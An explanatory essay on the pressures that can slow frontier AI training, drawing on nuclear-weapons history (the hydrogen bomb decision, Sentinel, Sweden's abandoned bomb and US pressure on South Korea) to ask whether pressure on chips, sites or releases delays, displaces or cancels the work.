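# Domestic and international pressures that restrain frontier AI training

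## Frontier AI training, and the pressures that can act on a state or a company

Frontier training is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of companies do it, most of them American. They need tens of thousands of specialised chips, electricity, land, skilled staff and a lot of money, and anyone who can withhold one of these has some power over how fast they train new models.

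Political scientists have studied for decades why some governments slowed, moved or abandoned weapons they could have built while their rivals continued. They have traced these decisions to cost, opposition among scientists and officials, public opinion and pressure from abroad. Companies that train frontier models now face versions of all four. These pressures do not necessarily slow the training itself, because much of the pressure is directed at building sites, chip shipments or the release of finished models.

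### From raw data to release

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. Developers call these strengths weights, and training is the process of setting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how a project runs from data to release.

Developers begin by collecting text, images and audio, largely from the internet, and paying people to sort and clean them. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict this data. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve the next one. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. These chips, which some developers own and others rent, sit in data centres that need a site, permits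 and a very large supply of power.

Pretraining yields a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then refine it, chiefly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Sometimes people judge the attempts, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check the answers or test the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this later work as moderately compute-intensive (compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models) and very labour-intensive, although artificially generated data is reducing the labour. Developers alternate between refining and testing the model until it does what they want.

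They then add the surrounding software, such as web search and filters against harmful requests, and release the result. A company can keep the weights private and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". It can also use a model internally before releasing it, and outsiders know very little about this internal use.

Each step depends on different things, so each is vulnerable to different pressures. Limits on chips or data affect pretraining most. Wages, and rules on hiring contractors across borders, matter more for cleaning and labelling data. A chip embargo and a strike by data labellers would therefore disrupt the same project at different times.

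Recent models suggest that holding back pretraining does not necessarily hold back the frontier. Developers track pretraining by its "loss", a measure of how badly the base model predicts text, so lower is better. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' losses with their scores on an index of general capability, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule against pretraining below a loss of 0.9 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

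Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI, a competitor, to use that measure as a shared limit. But OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read them as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A pressure that restrains only pretraining therefore leaves a developer able to improve its models by other means.

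Developing a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars, and only five companies had been able to spend that much by mid-2026, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts. It described two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, as the leaders and largely dismissed Meta. But by September, new models from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI all ranked above the best Chinese model.

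That Chinese model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. It ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The other leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba. Estimates of how far behind they are vary with the month and the measure. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the best closed ones at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By November, the same outlet's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate of up to nine months.

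### Explanations from outside and from inside

A government or company that could build something powerful may hold back because of pressure from outside or from within. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose work defined neorealism, made this distinction for states. System-level explanations rest on a state's rivals and the balance of power, while unit-level explanations rest on its own costs, leaders, institutions and public. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) argues that a system-level theory explains why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences, and that when they behave differently, the reasons are internal.

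Both kinds of answer are common in arguments about AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a system-level answer. He argues that democracies can practise pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping altogether) only up to the size of their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Zilan Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and doubts that any lead would feel large enough in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a unit-level answer. It claims that much of the lobbying behind talk of a race with China comes from the American technology industry, which has its own interest in competitive policies.

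Waltz thought the system-level account could explain what a state does only when outside pressures outweigh the state's internal leanings, which he said "seldom happens". An earlier essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989), similarly argues that the effects of structure must supplement unit-level explanations of war rather than replace them.

Waltz took the idea from economics. In a perfectly competitive market every firm must do what the market requires, so an economist can predict a firm's behaviour without knowing anything about it. Where a few large firms share a market, they constrain one another without dictating what each will do, so the economist also has to study the firms themselves. Waltz modelled relations between states on this second kind of market, and frontier AI is a market of that kind. Anthropic cannot ignore what OpenAI does next, but it has some room to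 choose its response, and pressure within the company can affect that choice.

### Sagan's three models

In the best-known account of what to look for inside a state, *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan compares three models.

In the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons because it faces a military threat, above all a rival's nuclear weapons, that it cannot counter any other way. Strong states build their own weapons, and weaker ones rely on an ally's. If the threat fades, the programme does too. This is the system-level explanation applied to nuclear weapons, and Sagan wrote the article to challenge the model's dominance.

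The domestic politics model explains decisions about a weapon by the interests of the people who gain or lose from it. Nuclear laboratories want money and prestige, parts of the armed forces want a role, and politicians want votes. A programme thrives when these groups form a coalition strong enough to control the decision, and it stalls when other groups win. In the norms model, weapons are symbols, and states acquire or renounce them according to shared beliefs about what a modern, legitimate state does, much as poor countries keep national airlines that make no commercial sense. Sagan added that norms rarely spread through ideas alone. The campaign against the slave trade, for example, was also backed by the British Navy.

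India is Sagan's main example of domestic politics shaping a decision about nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. Under the security model, India should have rushed to build its own or sought protection from a nuclear power, but it did neither consistently. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of an estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one with an estimate below $21 million, which left out the reactors and the value of the scientists' time. Shastri agreed to a limited secret project, but Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, ordered it stopped. India did not test a device until 1974, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's popularity was at a low. The defence minister heard of the final decision ten days before the test. Sagan concedes that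 there is no firm evidence of Gandhi's motives.

South Africa's official explanation for building and giving up nuclear weapons fits poorly with the dates. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had built its six bombs because of a Soviet threat and had given them up because that threat was gone. He said the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 had made the threat worse. But preliminary research began in 1971, and engineers secretly tested a non-nuclear scale model in May 1974, before the Cubans came. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. Officials also burned the programme's records before revealing that it had existed. Sagan takes this as a strong sign that the outgoing government feared leaving the bomb to the African National Congress.

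*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which compares several cases, disputes the view that security matters less than once thought. It concludes that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security concerns shape both. Sagan claims only that each model explains some cases well and others badly, which is reason enough to examine each case separately.

### Four pressures

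Four pressures recur when a programme slows. The most obvious is domestic cost, which includes both money and the other possible uses of the scientists, land or electricity. Bhabha's estimate omitted those other uses.

Elite opposition is resistance from people with standing inside the system, such as scientists, ministers, officers and senior staff. It can work without a public movement, as Sarabhai's order did. Public opinion works through voters, protesters and neighbours, and it does not always restrain. After India's test, nine in ten of those who had heard of it told pollsters they were proud, and support for Gandhi rose by a third within a month.

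International pressure includes sanctions, military threats, promises of protection, and export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology to certain countries. It belongs with the other three pressures because it works by changing incentives and coalitions inside the target state, though strictly it is not a unit-level pressure, since it starts outside that state. Carl Robichaud, who has spent more than a decade funding work on nuclear security, argued in the magazine Asterisk that only nine countries have the bomb because most of the others decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Controls and the threat of sanctions added to the drawbacks, while alliances reduced the benefits.

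Sagan describes how outside pressure can affect domestic coalitions. If a lender deducts the cost of a suspect nuclear programme from a country's loans, the programme's opponents at home gain an argument. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created officials in foreign and defence ministries with a professional stake in preserving it. Domestic and international pressures partly overlap, because a promise of protection also alters a state's position among its rivals. Sagan warns that, on the domestic politics model, most of what determines whether a state seeks nuclear weapons is beyond outsiders' control.

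The discussion so far concerns states, but frontier AI is usually developed by companies, which are exposed in ways that a defence ministry is not. Investors can decline to fund the next model, employees can leave for a competitor, a judge can issue an order against the company, and a landowner can refuse to sell land for a data centre. Governments can also pressure companies. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models offline, as Mowshowitz recounted in *AI #173*. But a company, unlike a state, can move its work to another country.

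### Four questions for every case

A protest, a sanction or an open letter can look like a success without slowing anything. Four questions help to tell, and they apply equally to a bomb and to a training run:

1. What did the pressure touch: training, chips, sites or release?
2. Who changed course?
3. Was the result delay, displacement or cancellation?
4. What would have happened anyway?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic affected release. Customers lost access to two models, but taking a finished model offline does not by itself stop work on its successor. The government made the decision and the company complied. Unlike a company that stops voluntarily, one that is ordered to stop has to wait for someone else to lift the order before it can resume.

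The third question is whether pressure delays, displaces or cancels the work. Delay means that the work happens later, as when Zhipu reportedly pushed back its releases in autumn 2026 as its access to advanced chips shrank. Displacement means that it happens elsewhere, as when Chinese developers rent chips in other Asian countries because they cannot buy them at home. Cancellation means that it does not happen. The closest case so far is South Africa's dismantling of its bombs, though they had already existed for years. A delay can matter a good deal in AI because the leading companies are a few months ahead of their competitors.

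The last question is the hardest. Sagan complains of scholars who see a decision and then work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it, and it is easy to do the same with AI. For example, Tom's Hardware put the Chinese lag at three to six months in September 2026 and up to nine months in November. Between those estimates, Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. But American developers also released stronger models and strengthened their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The organisation behind one of the main rankings also changed its method, which pushed Chinese models slightly further down. The chip rules may well have contributed to the wider gap, but its size doesn't show by how much.

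## Weapons programmes opposed at home: the hydrogen bomb, Sentinel and the Swedish bomb

American scientists tried to stop the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but failed. Twenty years later, residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle forced the government to move the Sentinel missile defence system away from their cities within months. At about the same time, Sweden, whose armed forces had openly asked for nuclear weapons, was giving up the idea of building them. Money, rivals and foreign governments also mattered in all three cases, so domestic opposition explains only part of each result.

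### The scientists and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected. Some physicists and politicians in Washington wanted to answer with a far larger weapon, which they called the "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use such a bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more of it.

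The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of its nine members attended, and all eight opposed a crash programme.

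The General Advisory Committee opposed the hydrogen bomb, or Super, but supported other work on nuclear weapons. In *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949), it asked the Commission for more effort on atomic weapons for battlefield use, said it was dissatisfied with the current output of bomb material, and advised against dismissing projects just because they were expensive. It gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. It objected to the Super because a bomb that could devastate hundreds of square miles had no obvious target except cities.

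The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one. They added that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but linked American restraint to diplomacy, with the president inviting other countries to make the same pledge. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that cheated, even without inspectors.

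The majority had an answer to the Soviet Union using a Super, but only a weak one to its merely having the weapon, and the military concentrated on this gap. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable".

The Commission itself was split. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the memorandum its chairman sent to President Truman, reports that three of the five members advised against the Super. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. All five shared some premises that helped the opponents, including that by 1956 a Super programme might add little to the area the United States could destroy, compared with continuing to make ordinary atomic bombs.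 But they also agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop a Super about as quickly as the United States could. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, argued that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

Strauss was not persuaded. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he argued that it was unwise to unilaterally renounce any weapon an enemy could reasonably be expected to have.

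Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. He had asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him, but had made up his mind before they came to see him. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, according to an account published by Oxford University Press. Truman announced the same day that work on all atomic weapons would continue, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

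On paper, the order was narrower than the crash programme its supporters wanted. In his letter to Lilienthal (1950), in the *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman asked the Commission to assess whether the weapon was technically feasible, at a pace it would settle with the Defense Department. But the advisers had already explained that the only way to find out whether a Super worked was to build and fire one. Officials also raised the problem in the paper behind a wider review of strategy that Truman ordered the same day, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. They asked whether a feasibility programme would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions", and it largely did. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full two-stage one in 1955.

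The opposition delayed the hydrogen bomb order by three months at most. The Soviet bomb was probably the main reason it lost, but the scientists were also badly placed to win the argument. They could only advise, and *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* recounts that when their advice moved from physics to strategy, the Joint Chiefs complained that they had gone outside their jurisdiction. Their opponents had direct access to the president. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed for an all-out effort and, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, apologised to Truman for what he called easily the longest letter he had ever sent him. Truman grumbled that the military was "blitzing" him, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, though he seems to have had little doubt about what he would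 decide.

Secrecy hurt the opponents more than the supporters. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement, and the Commission wanted Truman to lead an informed public discussion. A long press article about the weapon appeared on 18 January, less than two weeks before the decision. But there was no real public debate, as an essay in The New York Review of Books points out, and hardly any complaint afterwards about how Truman had decided. Voters were not involved, and no member of Congress had to answer to angry constituents.

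The scientists did control their own labour, which the programme needed. The Commission doubted that an all-out effort could succeed unless leading scientists supported the policy. But the programme did not need all of them. Edward Teller and others were eager to start, and some who had refused changed their minds. The physicist Hans Bethe declined to join in 1949 but worked on the bomb after the Korean War began.

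Herbert York, who became the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, looked back at the committee's declassified report a quarter of a century later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that the committee's opposition had been basically correct.

### Sentinel and the suburbs

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, drew the opposite lesson. In August 1969, during a debate on missile defence, he told the Senate that it was "our good fortune" that Truman had rejected the scientists' advice. His speech, in the Congressional Record (1969), gave a long list of eminent scientists who had wrongly said that something would not work. It unfairly included Oppenheimer's committee, which had thought the hydrogen bomb would probably work. The previous year, opposition from people in Seattle had made Jackson help move a missile base.

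The base was part of Sentinel, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had announced in September 1967. Sentinel's main purpose was to protect the whole country against the few missiles that China might be able to launch in the 1970s. The plan included 480 long-range Spartan interceptors and 192 short-range Sprints, according to the Army historian Lang (2015) in *Today in Space and Missile Defense History*. Both carried nuclear warheads. McNamara explicitly rejected defending cities against a large Soviet attack, because he thought it was impossible at any price and feared that trying would push Moscow into building more missiles.

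A Spartan missile could reach about 400 miles, so its base did not need to be near a city. In November 1967 the Army nevertheless announced ten areas to survey, eight of them near big cities. *Stopping Sentinel*, a sympathetic history of the scientists' campaign written in the 1970s, blames this choice on two Pentagon research officials, John Foster and Daniel Fink. Several of their superiors and colleagues wanted to be able to expand the "thin" shield into a thick one against the Soviet Union, and only that purpose required sites close to cities. Fink later said he would never have allowed those sites if he had foreseen the outcry.

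In Seattle the Army wanted Fort Lawton, an old base that the city had been planning to turn into a park. Physicists at the University of Washington briefed the mayor and citizens' groups, and by autumn 1968 the opposition ranged from the local Audubon Society to the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Jackson, one of the strongest supporters of missile defence in Congress, conceded that the Army might find another site. In December it chose Bainbridge Island, a well-off residential area across the water, but residents there objected too. Their congressman, also a hawk, urged the Army to go somewhere else.

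The Chicago campaign began when John Erskine, a physicist at the nearby Argonne National Laboratory, read about a proposed site in his community newspaper. He and his colleagues spent two weeks studying the system, then took the story to the press. On 15 November 1968, two-inch headlines about atomic missile sites in the western suburbs appeared in Chicago. At a meeting in Westchester, where the town dump was a possible site, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people raised their hands against it. The Army declined to send anyone, saying information about the sites was classified.

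It then moved the proposed site to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb north of the city. This time Foster himself flew in with the general in charge of Sentinel. Foster admitted that the system might be expanded to defend against Soviet missiles, and the general insisted that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The Argonne physicists attended and handed out maps of the sixty square miles that a warhead would flatten if it exploded. One village board after another voted against the site, and a citizens' group sued the Army.

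Most of these physicists thought an accident was very unlikely and worried far more about the arms race. The public had largely ignored the arms race for more than twenty years, and some of the physicists were disillusioned that it took "bombs in the backyard" to get attention. But the argument about accidents did stir up opposition. More than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts, early in 1969, and a former senior Army official who attended wrote to Foster the next morning that Congress might have to cancel the system. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, nearly all opposed to missile defence. The congressman who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also began to have doubts, as one proposed site near Los Angeles was half a mile from his home.

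The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, stopped all land purchases and construction in February 1969. On 14 March President Nixon announced that the sites would move away from the cities. The new version, Safeguard, would mainly protect American missile silos from a Soviet first strike, starting with bases in North Dakota and Montana.

The protest had therefore quickly moved the planned missile sites, but it had not cancelled anything. According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973), research and development continued without interruption during the halt, and $861.4 million of Sentinel money went to Safeguard. Some of the scientists regarded their victory as hollow, because they feared that a system nobody had to live beside would be politically easier to build. Jackson, for example, had helped to get the missiles out of Seattle and could now vote to put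 them in Montana.

#### The Senate votes

The Senate vote that followed was closer than the scientists had feared. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* describes the opponents' manoeuvres on 6 August 1969. Their main proposal, from the Democrat Philip Hart and the Republican John Sherman Cooper, would have paid for research on missile defence but banned deployment. Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican opponent of Safeguard, would not vote for any Safeguard money, even for research. The first amendment she offered, which would have ended all Safeguard funding, lost heavily. Hart and Cooper's side feared defeat without her and persuaded her to offer another, which would still end Safeguard but allow research on other missile defences. The Senate split 50–50 on it.

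The table gives the main roll calls as listed by Voteview, an archive of votes in Congress.

| Date | What the amendment would have done | For | Against | Voteview entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Withhold missile defence money until July 1969 | 34 | 52 | Vote 469 |
| 6 August 1969 | End all Safeguard spending, including research | 11 | 89 | Vote 53 |
| 6 August 1969 | End Safeguard but spare research on other systems | 50 | 50 | Vote 54 |
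| 6 August 1969 | Allow research but forbid deployment | 49 | 51 | Vote 55 |
| 7 August 1969 | Allow Safeguard but not the purchase of operational missiles | 27 | 70 | Vote 56 |
| 12 August 1970 | Remove $322.2 million for additional sites | 47 | 52 | Vote 483 |

Safeguard would have survived without Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote, although *Stopping Sentinel* credits him with saving it by breaking a tie. Smith's amendment needed a majority, so it had already failed at 50–50, and Agnew's vote only changed the recorded result to 50–51.

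The first row of the table shows that in June 1968, before the protests in Chicago and Reading, only 34 senators wanted even to delay the funding. Fourteen months later, 50 were ready to stop the system. The suburban protests contributed to that shift. Time's *The ABM*, written during the dispute, asked why a weapon that experts had discussed for years was suddenly causing such fervour, and pointed first to the Army's choice of sites. But much else had changed too. A Republican had replaced a Democrat in the White House, which made it easier for Democrats to vote no. The Army's own history also cites cost overruns, inflation, competing social needs and approaching arms talks with Moscow.

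By then the sites were far from any suburb, and the argument was about whether Safeguard would work. Its radars were vulnerable, and nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions. An attacker could also defeat it with fairly cheap countermeasures, which Bethe and another physicist, Richard Garwin, had described in *Scientific American* in 1968. Each year Congress became less willing to pay for the system. In 1970 the Senate Armed Services Committee, normally friendly to the Pentagon, refused four sites meant mainly for defence against China. The Senate narrowly approved two more sites to protect missile silos, after a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American arms negotiator called the expansion essential to the talks. In 1971 the committee refused even an option to defend Washington.

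The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 then limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites and 200 interceptors each. The Senate approved it 88 to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The treaty and the domestic opposition reinforced each other. The administration had maintained support for Safeguard in Congress by calling it a bargaining chip, and Laird testified that he accepted the treaty because he had concluded Congress would never pay for the full system.

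Only the North Dakota site was finished. Construction began in April 1970. *International ABM Day* (Lang, 2013) describes how protesters interrupted preparations there a month later, but they did not stop the project. The site became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. Suburban protest had got the system relocated and made it a national issue, but cost, technical doubt and the treaty kept it small.

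### Sweden keeps the option open

Sweden stayed out of the Second World War and, afterwards, out of NATO. It had an advanced arms industry and its own uranium, and it seriously feared a Soviet invasion across the Baltic. Within weeks of Hiroshima the armed forces asked the new defence research institute, FOA, what it could find out about the atomic bomb, and by 1948 FOA was studying how Sweden might make one. A partly state-owned company, AB Atomenergi, planned reactors that would run on Swedish uranium and produce electricity, but could also produce plutonium for weapons.

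In 1954 Sweden's supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. The military had in mind about a hundred small ones, to use against an invasion fleet and the ports it sailed from. The Conservative opposition was in favour. The governing Social Democrats were split. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards a bomb, but his foreign minister, Östen Undén, was firmly against it.

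The first opposition within the party came from the Social Democratic Women's League, led by Inga Thorsson, which came out against a Swedish bomb in 1956 and annoyed some of the leadership. A 1957 poll found slightly more Swedes for a bomb than against it, so the League was not simply repeating majority opinion. Writers and other intellectuals started a wider campaign in 1958. The League had more influence than its size would suggest because the government had a very thin margin in parliament and Erlander could not risk a split in his own party.

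He avoided one by putting off the decision. In 1958 the government rejected FOA's proposal for research on building a bomb but funded research on protection against other countries' bombs. A party committee chaired by Erlander, with Olof Palme as its secretary, then recommended keeping Sweden's "freedom of action". This let opponents say there was no bomb programme and supporters say Sweden could still have one later.

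The two kinds of research were hard to separate, since predicting what a nuclear weapon will do requires knowing a good deal about how it works. The Swedish historian Thomas Jonter found through archival research that the protection research covered much of what a bomb designer would need. A 1985 report in the magazine *Ny Teknik* that weapons work had continued until 1972 caused a scandal, although a government inquiry later concluded that the work had stayed within the limits set by parliament.

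Meanwhile the armed forces lost interest. The services had wanted nuclear weapons when they expected extra money for them, but by the early 1960s it was clear that the money would have to come out of conventional forces. The air force, an early advocate, was about to develop an expensive new combat aircraft, the Viggen, and did not want to give it up to pay for a bomb. Producing plutonium was also becoming harder to justify. The United States was offering cheap enriched uranium for civilian reactors, on condition that Sweden used it only for peaceful purposes, so the Swedish reactors made less commercial sense.

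Outsiders were slow to notice that Sweden was turning away from the bomb. According to Asterisk, McNamara still listed Sweden in 1963 among eight countries that might have nuclear weapons within ten years. By 1965 the Swedish military had stopped asking for nuclear weapons. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and its last weapons-related plutonium work ended around 1972.

### Coalitions, identities or American protection

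Two well-known theories attribute nuclear restraint to causes within the state. Sagan's domestic politics model does too, but each of these theories is more specific about which actors matter.

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) distinguishes ruling coalitions by how they stay in power. Some rely on economic growth through trade and foreign investment. A nuclear programme hurts them even if the bomb itself is cheap, because it frightens investors, invites sanctions and strengthens the parts of the state that oppose open markets. Other coalitions rely on protected industries, a large military sector and nationalist feeling. They have less to lose from foreign reactions, and a bomb can help them politically at home. Solingen uses this difference to explain why most East Asian governments gave up nuclear ambitions while several Middle Eastern ones pursued them.

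Sweden met the theory's conditions, but they don't explain why it changed its mind about the bomb. It lived by exports, and the Social Democrats depended on growth to pay for the welfare state. But the country was just as dependent on exports in 1954, when Erlander leaned towards a bomb, as in 1968, when his government signed the treaty, and the same party led the government throughout. The parties' positions don't fit the theory well either, because the Conservatives, who were close to business, were the keenest on nuclear weapons. The theory explains the reactor programme better. Using Swedish uranium and technology was meant to make the country self-sufficient, and the government gave this up when buying from the Americans became cheaper.

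In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans focuses instead on individual leaders, whom he classifies by how they see their nation in relation to its main rival. They may see the rival as a natural enemy or as a competitor with some common interests, and their own nation as the rival's equal or its inferior. Hymans argues that only "oppositional nationalists", who see an enemy and feel at least equal to it, have the mixture of fear and pride that makes a leader want the bomb badly enough to order one. In his view, few states have nuclear weapons because such leaders are rare.

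This fits Erlander fairly well. He feared the Soviet Union but did not see Sweden as its equal or its rival for power, and he was content to postpone the decision for years. An oppositional nationalist would have been much less patient. Hymans also distinguishes between wanting the ability to build a bomb and deciding to build one, and for most of two decades Sweden wanted only the ability. His theory explains the people around Erlander less well. Swedlund wanted the bomb and Undén didn't, and the air force changed its mind without any obvious change in how its officers saw Sweden, a shift more simply explained by their budget.

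The rival reading is that Sweden could do without a bomb because American nuclear weapons already protected it. American officials did not want a Swedish bomb, but they also wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Sweden. By 1960 American policy was to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Sweden was officially neutral, but a Swedish government commission reported in 1994 that Swedish governments had secretly prepared to receive Western military help from about 1949. Swedish planners also came to assume that an attack on Sweden would be part of a wider war, in which the Soviet Union could spare only a fraction of its forces.

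American protection probably made it much easier for Sweden to stop, and it would help explain why the generals accepted the programme's end so calmly. It does not explain the timing very well, because the Women's League came out against the bomb in 1956 and the government refused to fund bomb research in 1958, before Washington had settled its policy. Most of the campaigners also knew nothing about the secret preparations. Britain and France faced a Soviet threat too, and they built nuclear weapons despite having a formal American guarantee through NATO.

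The most convincing explanation is that these causes acted in sequence. In the late 1950s the armed forces wanted a bomb and the prime minister was open to one, but opposition within his party made approval too risky. The decision was put off for several years, during which the costs became clearer, the Americans offered cheaper reactor fuel and the military found other uses for its money. The women's campaign had won only a delay in 1958, but by the time the question came back, hardly anyone still wanted the bomb. It also helped that Sweden had not yet built anything. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* argues that weapons become harder to give up once jobs, contracts and national myths have grown up around them, and Swedish politicians faced few of these obstacles.

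## Weapons programmes pressed from abroad: Taiwan and South Korea

American protection made it easier for Sweden to do without a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had far more of that protection, but they started weapons programmes largely because they feared losing it. The United States stopped both programmes. South Korea gave up its best route to bomb material about eighteen months after American diplomats became suspicious. In 1976, 1977 and 1978, Taiwan promised to stop, but it was still working on a secret plutonium plant ten years later.

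### Park Chung-hee and the French plant

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled the country, objected strongly. Washington had reacted cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969, and Park came to doubt that the United States would defend South Korea. He launched a secret weapons programme, Project 890, in the early 1970s. *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) traces the American response through declassified documents.

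Park's scientists needed plutonium. Reactors produce it in their fuel, but it must then be chemically separated from the rest of the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. South Korea first approached American and Japanese companies for the technology, met opposition from Washington, and turned to France in May 1972. In April 1975 it signed a contract for a plant with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, according to Choi and Lee's *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024).

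By then the Americans knew about Park's weapons plans. In July 1974 their embassy in Seoul had reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners eventually wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. In November, officials warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. A French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. Officials in Washington already saw such sales as risky, because India had tested a nuclear device that May with plutonium from a Canadian reactor.

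Before making any demand, American officials got Seoul to accept that the United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors. They also heard from a French official that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object to a cancellation if the company recovered its costs. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a power reactor, had already pushed it into ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

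In the late summer of 1975, Ambassador Richard Sneider asked South Korean ministers to cancel the reprocessing plant they were buying from France. He warned that Congress would otherwise refuse an Export-Import Bank loan for Kori II, the country's second American-built power reactor, and that future nuclear cooperation would be at risk. The ministers declined, arguing that the plant was only for study and that Japan was buying a much larger one from France.

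The South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, also argued in October that the plant was too small to matter. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that a year of uninterrupted operation would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Hahm called the point "devastating" and admitted that South Korea might have to cancel the plant, but his government again refused. Kissinger's advisers thought the government was partly bluffing, and in December he approved stronger pressure, first on the prime minister and then, if necessary, on Park.

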